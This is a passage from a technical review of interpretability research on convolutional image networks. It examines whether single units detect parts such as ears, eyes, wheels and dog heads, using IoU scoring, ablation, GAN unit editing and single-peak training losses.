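| Minimum for a match | IoU above 0.04 | IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75 | IoU of 0.04 |

### The heads of all the people

The 2020 paper has an example that looks very much like a global detector. The network is a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". In one photograph, a single unit's active region corresponds to the heads of all the people. The network was not given labels for heads during training. Real heads differ in pose and surroundings, so weight sharing alone doesn't explain why the unit responds to all of them.

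However, this is a single photograph that the team chose as an illustration. It doesn't show how often the unit misses a head in other photographs or responds to something else, such as a ball.

The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of this network together matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 25 parts, the most of any layer, but only 28 kinds of object. Several concepts, including "head", matched more than one unit.

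Most of the part labels in these counts are artificial. For each of the 335 object classes, Bau and colleagues added four parts, the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object. These make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels, so a unit that "matches a part" may match the upper half of some object rather than something like an ear or a wheel.

A unit for aeroplanes in the same layer gives better evidence of generalization. Its IoU with aeroplanes in scene photographs was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its highest response in each image separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different dataset, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). That is good for a single unit in a network trained without aeroplane labels. However, the test uses only the highest response, so a second aeroplane in the image does not affect the result.

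Some correctly labelled units also respond to similar-looking objects. In the 2017 study, a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, well above the minimum for a label. The images that activated it most strongly showed both jets and white ellipsoids.

### The same score for one ear or two

IoU measures overlap in area, so it cannot show how many instances a unit found. Suppose a cat has two visible ears, each with area A. A unit that covers all of one ear and nothing else has an intersection of A and a union of 2A, which gives an IoU of 0.5. A unit that covers both ears plus an area of 2A in the background has an intersection of 2A and a union of 4A, so its IoU is also 0.5.

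In general, if a unit covers a share f of the labelled area, and also covers background equal to b times the labelled area, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{f}{1+b}$$

A unit could reach the minimum score of 0.04 by covering 4 per cent of the labelled area and no background, or by covering all of the labelled area and an area of background 24 times as large.

When the ears differ in size, a unit that misses one can score higher than a unit that covers both. If the near ear has an area of 3A and the far ear an area of A, a unit that covers only the near ear scores 3A/4A, or 0.75. A unit that covers both ears plus 2A of background scores 4A/6A, or 0.67.

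The score sums pixels over the whole dataset, so large instances count for more than small ones. Suppose one close-up shows an ear of 10,000 pixels and 100 other photographs each show one ear of 100 pixels. A unit that covers only the ear in the close-up scores 0.5, although it misses the other 100 ears.

The threshold can also make a unit seem to miss instances. If heads take up 2 per cent of all pixels and only 0.5 per cent of a unit's values count as active, the active region can cover at most a quarter of the total head area. A unit could respond to every head, but its weaker responses would fall below the threshold. The 2020 version raises the allowance to 1 per cent, which in this example would still cover at most half of the head area.

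To count instances, researchers could keep the outline of each ear separate and check how much of each one the unit covers. They would also have to report the active area outside the ears.

### Removing units from the classifier

A unit's overlap with a label doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested whether it does by setting units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how accurately the network could tell one type of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

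For ski resorts, the four units whose individual removal did the most damage matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing larger sets gave these results:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scene types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across scene types, removing the 20 most important units for a scene type reduced accuracy on that type to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 units reduced accuracy by only 3.6 per cent. Units that were important for many scene types tended to match their concepts better.

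These strong effects make it hard to argue that units with recognizable names are irrelevant to what the network does. But the result depends on a set of 20 units that the team selected for their importance to a scene rather than for a shared concept. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a network loses all its units for heads.

The ablation zeroes each map at every location, so it also doesn't show whether the network uses the response to a second head. VGG-16's convolutional layers feed into fully connected ones, so the network could in principle treat a head on the left differently from a head on the right.

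The 2020 study also looked at an adversarial attack, in which an almost invisible change to a picture of a ski resort made the network classify it as a bedroom. The change weakened the responses of units for snow and mountains, and it strengthened the responses of units for beds, sofas and heads at places where the picture showed none of these. So a "head" unit can respond strongly where there is no head, at least when someone has altered the image on purpose.

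### Switching parts on and off in generated images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its units are active before the picture exists, so a tree unit in a generator may help draw trees but doesn't detect them. Researchers can test a unit more directly in a generator than in a classifier, by changing the unit and seeing what happens to each object in the picture.

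Bau and colleagues took a network that generates outdoor pictures of churches and switched off the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The trees became fewer and smaller, and the network filled the gaps with walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

The same 20 units affected trees in many different pictures, so they aren't specific to one tree in one place. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units draw trees too. A window unit in a kitchen generator didn't account for every window either. Its highest response predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive.

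How well removal works also depends on the object and the scene. In a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could remove most people, curtains and windows by switching off 20 units for each. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser, but rarely removed them. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. The team hypothesized that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Conference rooms need chairs, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

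The team also switched units on at chosen places and found that the effect depended on the surroundings. Activating 20 door units at one position on a church wall usually produced a door whose size and style fitted the building. This worked especially well where there was already a window. The same activation in the sky or on a tree produced almost nothing, because later layers suppressed it.

The 2020 paper applies this in a painting tool, where a user's brush strokes switch a concept's units on or off at the chosen spot. The units can therefore act on one place at a time, as a feature map with separate peaks would suggest. However, the removal measurements give the total area that disappears, so a 50 per cent reduction in window area could mean that one of two equal windows is gone or that both have shrunk by half.

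### Is an overlap of 4 per cent enough?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that the evidence that single units represent concepts is very weak. He calls the minimum IoU of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and notes that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass the minimum, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit at all.

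He also says that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice of 0.04, but Bau and colleagues briefly defend it on the grounds that a different minimum changes the number of matches but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This is a reasonable defence for comparing networks. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects wheels, because the difference between 0.04 and 0.3 matters a great deal for that purpose.

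A unit can score low even if it detects every instance of a part. The threshold fixes the size of a unit's active region in advance. If a part takes up only 0.1 per cent of the pixels and the unit must be active on 0.5 per cent, even a unit that covers every instance can score at most about 0.2. In the 2020 version, the labels are also imperfect, because the segmentation network that produced them had a mean IoU of only 28.8 per cent for parts. Finally, a grid of 14 by 14 positions, stretched over an image 224 pixels wide, is too coarse to trace the outline of a small ear.

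IoU is a better measure than most alternatives, as one of only five scores that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' label checks. But those checks compare different labels for one unit, so they don't test whether IoU can distinguish between different units, such as the two ear detectors, which get the same score on the same correct labels.

Freiesleben also requires that removing a unit impair whatever the network does with the concept. He cites a 2018 follow-up in which removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. The much larger losses in the 2020 experiments partly answer this objection, but they come from removing 20 units at once, so they are better evidence that a small group of units matters than that one unit represents one concept.

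### One concept, several units

According to Freiesleben, up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane". Each unit may cover some types of airplane, or many units may do nearly the same thing. IoU doesn't distinguish between these cases, and either would weaken the claim that the network has one detector for each concept.

Single units do have some special status. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and mixed them with a random rotation, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80 per cent. If concepts were spread evenly over all possible combinations of channels, the number would have stayed about the same.

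Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested whether combinations nevertheless do better. They thresholded the maps of all filters in a layer as in Network Dissection, then learned a weight for each filter to predict which pixels belong to a concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

Here A_k(x) is the map of filter k, T_k is its threshold, and the function in double-struck type is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and pixels with a value above one half count as part of the concept. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the formula uses only a single filter.

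The combination scored at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and 91.6 per cent in the first. For parts, the average score peaked with about eight filters. This is consistent with the box-based test, in which a small set of complementary filters located parts better than one filter did.

Small parts may be an exception. When the combination did worse, the concept usually had few training examples or took up less than 1 per cent of the image. So the average result is weak evidence about parts as small as a cat's ear.

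Fong and Vedaldi also computed IoU separately for each image. For "dog" and "train", the best single filter scored zero on many images that contained the object, often because no response passed the threshold. IoU computed over the whole dataset doesn't show these failures. A filter can therefore miss many dogs even if the images that activate it most strongly all show dogs.

A single filter can also help represent several concepts. One AlexNet filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. On a scale from -1 to 1, the learned weights for "wheel" have a similarity of 0.86 to those for "bicycle", 0.66 to those for "motorbike" and 0.48 to those for "water wheel". This suggests that different kinds of wheel share filters to some extent. However, the high similarity to "bicycle" suggests that the combination of filters for "wheel" may not clearly separate the part from the whole object.

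Single units remain relevant despite the results for combinations. In the last convolutional layer, a filter's own score correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82 per cent of concepts, counting negative weights as zero. The combinations therefore rely heavily on filters that also score well alone. Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights with labels, so their results show what information is available in a layer, but not that the network itself combines the filters in this way.

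### One unit, a formula of concepts

A unit may have a low IoU because it responds to something that has no label of its own. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for logical formulas that describe a unit better than a single word. For example, one unit in ResNet-18 matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" better than "water". Network Dissection had named another unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

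Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. At each step, the search extends the ten best formulas with another concept and keeps the ten best results. With up to ten concepts per formula, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some improvement is expected because a longer formula has more freedom to fit the data. Even then, the overlap between formula and unit was on average only about a tenth of their combined area.

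They also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. About a third of the meaningful units had formulas whose words seemed unrelated, although the images shared a visual pattern. One matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", apparently because all three have vertical rails.

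The unit for vertical rails might respond to both sides of a cot in a picture, and someone who saw only cots could call it a detector of cot sides. The formula suggests that it responds to a simpler pattern that occurs on many objects.

Formulas of this kind still cannot express "both ears". They apply to one pixel at a time, and no pixel belongs to both the left and the right ear, so "left ear AND right ear" describes an empty region. "Left ear OR right ear" describes the same region as "ear". Separate labels for left and right ears would at least identify the precise one-ear detector from the earlier example, which would score 1 for its own side and 0.5 for "ear". But they wouldn't distinguish between the left ears of two different cats.

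*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. The search separates pixels with one label from pixels with several, uses this to calculate the highest score each partial formula could still reach, and discards those that cannot lead to the best formula. Where concepts overlap, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas found by beam search were not the best ones, so some published names for units are wrong by the method's own standard.

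*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human labels with segmentation models that can look for concepts outside a fixed list. In one comparison, formulas based on human labels had a mean IoU of 0.077, while the means for four such models ranged from 0.189 to 0.269. Formulas based on a model with a fixed list reached 0.193, so much of the gain seems to come from using a model's labels rather than from the larger vocabulary.

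Both papers still score overlap by area, so neither a better formula nor a richer set of labels solves the problem of the two ears. The main table in Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 review of evaluation methods lists scores for whole inputs, pieces of text and pixels, but none for separate instances of a part.

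## Interpretable CNNs: the case for one filter per part instance

The box test on AlexNet rewards a filter for responding to a second wheel. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead wanted each filter in a network's last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, at one place in the image. They regarded repeated responses as a sign that a filter had learned something simpler than a part, and designed a training method to discourage them.

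### Why a second response might suggest texture

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a shape recurring in different regions of an object is more likely to be a low-level texture, such as a colour or an edge, than a high-level part. For example, they suggest that a network may use different filters for the left and right eye because the eyes' surroundings are mirror images rather than copies.

There is a reasonable argument for using a separate filter for each instance of a part. Deep in the network, the receptive field of a filter centred on a cat's eye also includes the nose, which lies to the right of one eye and to the left of the other. A filter that responds equally to both eyes can't use the nose's side to identify them. A filter that uses less of the surroundings has less information for distinguishing an eye from similar patterns. For example, one that only matches a dark disc on pale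 fur will also respond to spots.

However, a filter can tolerate mirrored surroundings without being this simple. InceptionV1's unit for dog heads facing either way is one example, and AlexNet's best wheel filter is probably another. Two well-separated peaks are also much weaker evidence of texture than a map with high activation all over the animal, because fur can activate a filter at dozens of positions, while a cat has only two ears.

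The argument about eyes also depends on how many animals are in the picture. If two cats face the camera, the picture has two left eyes with similar surroundings, and a filter for left eyes should respond to both.

### A template for every position

The method handles one filter at a time. The filter's feature map has n by n positions, and the part could appear at any of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined n² positive templates, one for each position μ. Each template is a grid of the same size as the map, with its highest value at μ:

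$$T_\mu(i,j) = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The double bars denote the total number of horizontal and vertical steps from μ, and τ and β are constants. When β is 4, the template falls to zero at a quarter of the map's width from μ and reaches its minimum of -τ at half the width. A separate negative template, equal to -τ everywhere, represents an image without the part.

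For each image, the network finds the strongest response in the map and selects the positive template centred there. It multiplies the map by this template, position by position, and sets negative results to zero, which removes all responses outside a diamond around the strongest one. On a map of 14 by 14 positions, the diamond extends three steps in each direction and contains at most 25 of the 196 positions.

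If a cat's ears are more than three steps apart, the mask passes this filter's response to only one of them on to the later layers, in testing as well as in training. The mask doesn't always separate instances, though, because both eyes of a small head can fit inside one diamond.

### How the loss penalises a second peak

The mask hides a second peak from later layers. An additional training loss discourages the filter from producing one in the first place. For filter f, this loss is minus the mutual information between the feature maps X and the templates T:

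$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(X;T) = \sum_{x,T} p(x,T)\,\big[\log p(x) - \log p(x|T)\big]$$

Here x is the feature map for one image, and p(x,T) is the probability of a map and a template occurring together, which equals p(T) times p(x|T). Mutual information measures how much a map reveals about which template it belongs to. It is high when each map clearly fits one template and none of the others. With the team's settings, all n² + 1 templates have the same prior probability p(T). The probability of a map given a template depends on how well the two match:

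$$p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big)$$

The constant Z_T makes the probabilities add up to one. A response near the centre of a positive template increases the sum, and a response far from the centre reduces it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, an extended version of the work, that the templates fall below zero to penalise responses away from the main peak.

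Zhang, Wu and Zhu showed that the loss can also be written as a sum of three terms:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(T) + H(T'|X) + \sum_x p(T^+,x)\,H(T^+|X=x)$$

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant. In the second, T′ only distinguishes the negative template from the positive ones taken together, so this term is low when the filter responds to one category of object and not to the others. The third term uses the entropy over T⁺, the set of positive templates, which measures how uncertain the part's position is, given the map. It therefore penalises a second peak.

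A row of eight positions illustrates this. For simplicity, τ is 1 and Z_T is the same for every template. The template then has the value 1 at its centre, 0.5 at one step away, 0 at two, -0.5 at three and -1 beyond that.

| Feature map | Match with the best template | Probability of the best template | Entropy over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 77% | 1.1 bits |
| 0 4 0 0 0 0 4 0 | 0 | 36% for each of two | 2.3 bits |

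In the second row, the template centred on one peak gains 4 from that peak and loses 4 because of the other. Two templates now fit equally well, so the entropy more than doubles. Training reduces the entropy by strengthening responses close to the highest peak and weakening those farther away. The loss penalises a response to a second ear in the same way as a stray response to the background.

Because of weight sharing, a filter can meet this requirement only by using differences in the two parts' surroundings or by instead detecting a part that appears only once. Zhang and colleagues found that the filters usually came to detect animals' heads, which they attribute to heads being the most distinctive part of most animals. Another possible reason is that each crop contains only one head, so a head filter satisfies the loss without distinguishing left from right.

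### Results on 37 kinds of animal

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 37 animal categories from three datasets, using crops around single animals. They modified AlexNet and three VGG networks. In each, they applied the mask and the loss to the last convolutional layer and added another layer of the same kind above it. They trained the modified and ordinary networks on the same images, starting from convolutional weights learned on ImageNet. They left out residual networks, whose skip connections usually mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

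They used two measures of how clearly a filter represents a part:

- Part interpretability adapts Network Dissection. It computes the IoU between a filter's strongest responses and a labelled part separately for each image, and counts a match if the IoU exceeds 0.2. The filter's score is the share of images with a match, for whichever part gives the highest share.
- Location instability takes the position of the filter's strongest response and measures its distance from a landmark, such as the head. The score is the standard deviation of this distance across images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Lower is better.

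The table lists values for the ordinary network first and the modified one second. VOC refers to the six animal categories of PASCAL-Part, and ILSVRC refers to 30 animal categories from an ImageNet contest.

| Network | Part interpretability (VOC) | Location instability (ILSVRC) | Accuracy, one category (ILSVRC) | Accuracy, six categories (VOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.146 → 0.091 | 96.28% → 95.38% | – |
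| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.147 → 0.090 | 97.34% → 95.77% | 81.93% → 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.145 → 0.090 | 97.62% → 95.64% | 78.15% → 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.144 → 0.085 | 98.58% → 96.67% | 89.71% → 91.60% |

Both improvements are large. In an image 224 pixels square, VGG-16's location instability falls from a standard deviation of about 46 pixels to about 27.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. In the one-category tests, where the network distinguishes one kind of animal from other images, VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.42 to 3.33 per cent. Its accuracy improved when it used a softmax loss to choose between the six VOC animals. In the 2017 version of their paper, Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggested that clearer filters early in training may have made later learning easier.

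The higher error rate in the one-category tests could mean that repeated responses help classification. But the modification also adds a layer and discards everything outside the diamond, not just second instances of a part, so the experiment doesn't show how much detecting a second ear helps.

### Why the scores do not test the claim about eyes

The VOC labels distinguish left eyes from right eyes and left ears from right ears. But to calculate part interpretability, Zhang and colleagues merged a cat's eyes, ears and nose with the rest of its head, and merged its left and right front legs. A filter for the left eye, a filter for the right eye and a filter for both are therefore all compared with the same "head" region.

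Merging the labels can even favour a filter that responds twice. Suppose each ear makes up 12 per cent of the head region. A filter that exactly covers both ears has an IoU of 0.24 with the head and counts as a match, while one that exactly covers a single ear has an IoU of 0.12 and doesn't. To test the claim about eyes, the team would have had to score the two sides separately, as researchers later did for large vision models.

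The mask also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues scored the modified networks on their maps after masking, which had already removed most responses far from the peak. If those responses lay outside the part, removing them raises the IoU whether or not training changed what the filter responds to. A fairer comparison would apply the same mask to the ordinary network's maps before scoring them.

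Location instability uses only the position of a filter's strongest response, so it ignores second peaks. A filter that responds to both ears gets the same score as one that responds only to the ear with the stronger response. The measure also uses distance without direction. If the centre of the head is at (0, 0) and the ears are at (-3, 4) and (3, 4), both ears are 5 units away. A filter whose strongest response switches between the ears from one image to the next would look perfectly stable relative to that landmark.

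Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how concentrated the responses are before masking. Their purity score is the share of a filter's total response that lies inside the diamond. On the VOC animals, VGG-16 scored 0.566 with the loss and 0.370 with the mask alone. The loss concentrates the responses, but even after training for a single peak, 43 per cent of the total response lay outside the diamond. Some of that outside response may be weak, diffuse activity rather than distinct second peaks.

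They also labelled filters by hand. In the network for cats, they labelled 55.8 per cent of the filters "eye" and 1.9 per cent "ear & horn". More than half of the filters responded to a part that comes in pairs. These filters would have been a good test of the original claim, but the labels don't record which eye a filter responds to, or whether it switches between them.

### What a training target can show

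Zhang and colleagues trained the filters to have a single peak, so even if every modified filter had responded at exactly one place, we couldn't infer how ordinary networks represent eyes or wheels. Their results show that a network can classify animals fairly well under this restriction. They don't show that networks without the restriction use separate filters for left and right parts, or that repeated responses in those networks represent textures.

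The 2019 version includes two controls that help identify which changes mattered. In the first, the team added an ordinary convolutional layer to VGG-16, without the mask or the loss. This reduced location instability on the ILSVRC animals from 0.144 to 0.121, while the full method reduced it to 0.085. The extra layer may therefore account for about 40 per cent of the improvement.

The second control kept the mask, which limits what the next layer receives, but dropped the loss, which penalizes second peaks. On the VOC animals, instability was 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with both, compared with 0.139 for the ordinary VGG-16. By this measure, the mask was enough in the top layer, and adding the loss made no useful difference. The loss did help in the lower of the two modified layers, where instability was 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both. The evidence that the loss produces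 more stable part detectors is therefore weaker than the headline results suggest, although the purity scores show that it does reduce scattered responses.

The loss also restricts each filter to a single category. In VGG-16 with a logistic loss, filters trained with the filter loss had an average peak response of 948.9 on their own category and 81.5 on other categories, a ratio of about 12. Without the filter loss, the averages were 40.5 and 12.9, a ratio of about 3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues justify the restriction by assuming that categories don't share parts, since the eyes of dogs and cats have different surroundings. A global eye detector, by contrast, should respond to eyes on both animals. In the 2017 version, Zhang, Wu and Zhu planned to add filters for parts that several categories share.

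Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method strongly assumes each image contains a single object. A street scene with several cars violates this assumption, as does the photograph in which VGG-16's head unit covered everyone's head. The single-peak rule would require a separate filter for each person's head, but the heads may not differ in any consistent way that would determine which filter responds to which head.

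### Splitting one filter into several parts

*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey by members of the same group, describes high-layer filters in networks trained without the single-peak rule as usually representing a mixture of patterns. This is another possible explanation for multiple peaks, besides texture. A filter that responds to a horse's head and neck has two peaks, and each may correspond to a real part.

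In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the patterns mixed together in a filter without retraining the network to produce one peak per filter. They assumed that a filter's map contains several peaks, some from object parts and some from noise. They represented each pattern as a node in a graph and connected it to related nodes in the layer above.

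The method treats a peak in a filter's map as a part if its position relative to related patterns is stable across images. Suppose a node for an ear usually lies 40 pixels above and 20 pixels to the left of a node for the face. After locating the face in a new image, the method looks for a response near the expected position of the ear. It assigns each node to the position that best combines a strong response with a suitable location. A dummy node accounts for peaks that fit none of the patterns.

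In principle, this allows one filter to represent both ears. A second node could have its expected peak 20 pixels to the right of the face, and the graph would then distinguish the ears by position, even though the filter responds to both in the same way. Novotny and colleagues also used position to distinguish identical objects.

The team fixed the number of nodes in advance, at 40 per filter in the two lower layers they used from VGG-16 and 20 in the two upper ones, so it doesn't measure how many parts a filter detects. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), a longer version of the work, likewise says only that several parts may trigger the same filter.

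In a test on birds, the nodes had much more stable positions than whole filters. Location instability was 0.1398 for filters and 0.0638 for nodes in VGG-16, and 0.1328 and 0.0848 in ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. The comparison is biased towards the nodes, because the method uses expected positions to place them and the test measures how stable their positions are.

A second test gives better evidence that the additional peaks are useful. With only three labelled heads, a model that combined many nodes located birds' heads with an average normalised error of 0.0862, compared with 0.3269 for a method that selected whole filters, even though the team had fine-tuned the second method's network on the same kind of bird images. The weaker peaks that the single-peak rule would remove may therefore contain useful information about parts, although the better result also depends on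 how the model combines the nodes.

### Dropping the single-peak rule

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), another team that included Quanshi Zhang, replaced the templates in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They criticised the earlier filters for representing only parts in "ball-like areas". They wanted filters that could also represent parts with complex shapes, and regions without a fixed shape, such as the sky.

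Citing Fong and Vedaldi's finding that networks usually represent a concept with several filters, they divided the filters of a layer into groups. Filters in the same group should respond to the same part or region, and different groups should respond to different ones. The loss compares the similarity of filters within each group to their similarity to all filters in the layer:

$$\text{Loss} = -\left(\frac{W_1}{V_1} + \dots + \frac{W_K}{V_K}\right)$$

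For group k, W_k is the total similarity over all pairs of filters in the group, and V_k is the total over all pairs of one filter in the group and any filter in the layer. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images, plus 1 so that it cannot be negative. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and sorting the filters into K groups.

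This loss doesn't penalise a second peak. If two filters both respond to both ears, their maps are highly correlated, so they can belong to the same group. If one filter responds to the left ear and another to the right, their peaks are in different places, so they tend to fall into different groups. The network can learn either arrangement.

In the one-category tests on VOC, VGG-16 reached 97.12 per cent accuracy with the new method, compared with 95.39 per cent with the single-peak method and 98.66 per cent for the ordinary network. The new method therefore recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the single-peak method. In classification among the six categories, however, it reached only 87.51 per cent, less than either of the others. The compositional filters covered more of the image than the single-peak filters and, at equal coverage, matched labelled regions more consistently.

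Shen and colleagues also found that filters in ordinary networks were on average hardly more consistent than randomly shuffled feature maps. This supports the view that most filters respond to a mixture of things. It doesn't rule out a few good part detectors like those in AlexNet, because the result is an average over all filters.

The evaluation again merged the eyes and ears into the head, and this time it also merged all four legs. It therefore cannot show whether the filters, which could now respond more than once, learned to detect both ears together or each ear separately.

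## Units that respond to only one version of a part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu suspected that networks use different filters for left and right eyes because the eyes' surroundings are mirror images. They didn't test this, but InceptionV1 has a roughly similar split, with separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how the network combines these units into ones that respond to both directions.

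### Two pathways for dog heads

ImageNet contains about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to dog features. Its dog-head circuit spans four layers. In the first three, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a parallel set responds to heads facing right. Each set excites later units for the same direction and inhibits units for the opposite one. Both sets excite units in the fourth layer.

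The connections are convolutions, so each is a small grid of weights that also shows where an earlier unit has to respond. For example, some units respond to a head with a neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the side where the head should be. The final units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads on different sides of their centre, so the snout is at about the same point in both cases.

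In a simplified version of the circuit, L is the evidence for a left-facing head and R is the evidence for a right-facing one. The left unit computes max(0, L − R), the right unit computes max(0, R − L), and the final unit adds the two.

| Evidence at one position | Left unit | Right unit | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5, R = 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| L = 1, R = 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| L = 5, R = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

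The last row shows why Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the real network the inhibition is probably only partial, and it acts only where the units' receptive fields overlap. Two dogs at opposite ends of a picture should therefore both activate the final unit, but if they are nose to nose, each might weaken the response to the other, which would be an unexpected failure in a detector of every dog head.

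The network could have achieved the same tolerance more crudely, with a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate solution.

### What the evidence leaves open

Olah and colleagues synthesised an image by adjusting its pixels to increase a final unit's response, and the result showed dog-head features in a geometrically impossible arrangement. Photographs that activate the unit supported the same interpretation. They also used the weights to show how earlier units feed into this one.

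The synthesised image establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it raised the unit's response. The photographs help check whether the unit also responds to something else. Together they are good evidence that dog heads activate the unit, but they don't show what share of heads it misses or what share of its responses are to other things. For simpler units that detect curves, the team had also used artificial curves at controlled angles and rebuilt the detector with weights set by hand. The team suggested a similar test using dog heads rendered from a 3D model, but reported no results.

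Another limitation is that the weights show what the left and right pathways could contribute, but not how much they contribute on a real photograph. Some evidence about eyes, fur and snouts bypasses these pathways and reaches the final units more directly. Many units also receive their input through two successive convolutions, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

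Olah and colleagues planned a later article that would test their account by editing the weights. One such test would silence the right-facing pathway. If the account is correct, the final units should lose most of their response to right-facing heads and keep their response to left-facing ones. If the direct routes produce most of the response, little would change.

### How generality depends on depth

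If a photograph shows two dogs facing left and one facing right, a unit in the left pathway should have two activation peaks, and a final unit should have three. Whether InceptionV1 has a unit that detects every dog head therefore depends on the layer. Similarly, an edge filter may miss the mirrored edge, but a later unit can combine that filter with its mirror image to detect both.

*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* also found this kind of tolerance late in networks trained to recognize objects. Units that respond similarly to left and right profiles of a face emerged in the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. These layers have no feature maps, so a unit there can respond to both views without showing where in the image either one is.

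Units in deeper layers aren't always more selective. One unit in a mid-to-late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A deeper unit may cover more versions of a part but also respond to more unrelated things.

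The car unit is also a rare example of a later unit that uses wheel responses at particular places, though Olah and colleagues don't report whether a second wheel raises its response.

### Textures anywhere, shapes in a set place

A unit can also be particular about where a pattern lies within its receptive field. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied this in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They synthesised several images at once for each unit. Each image had to activate the unit strongly while differing as much as possible from the others:

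$$L = \sum_i y_i + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here y_i is the unit's response to image x_i, P(x_i) is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. The team chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90 per cent of the maximum. The differences among the resulting images show what can vary while the unit still responds strongly.

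Each image was exactly the size of the unit's receptive field, so the method tests the response at one position in the feature map. It doesn't measure the tolerance to shifts that the whole map gets from weight sharing.

One unit in the network's third block of layers responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Another unit in the same layer responded only when a circular shape appeared in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape's size and colour could vary. Cadena and colleagues call the first kind texture detectors and the second shape detectors, and treat them as two ends of a spectrum.

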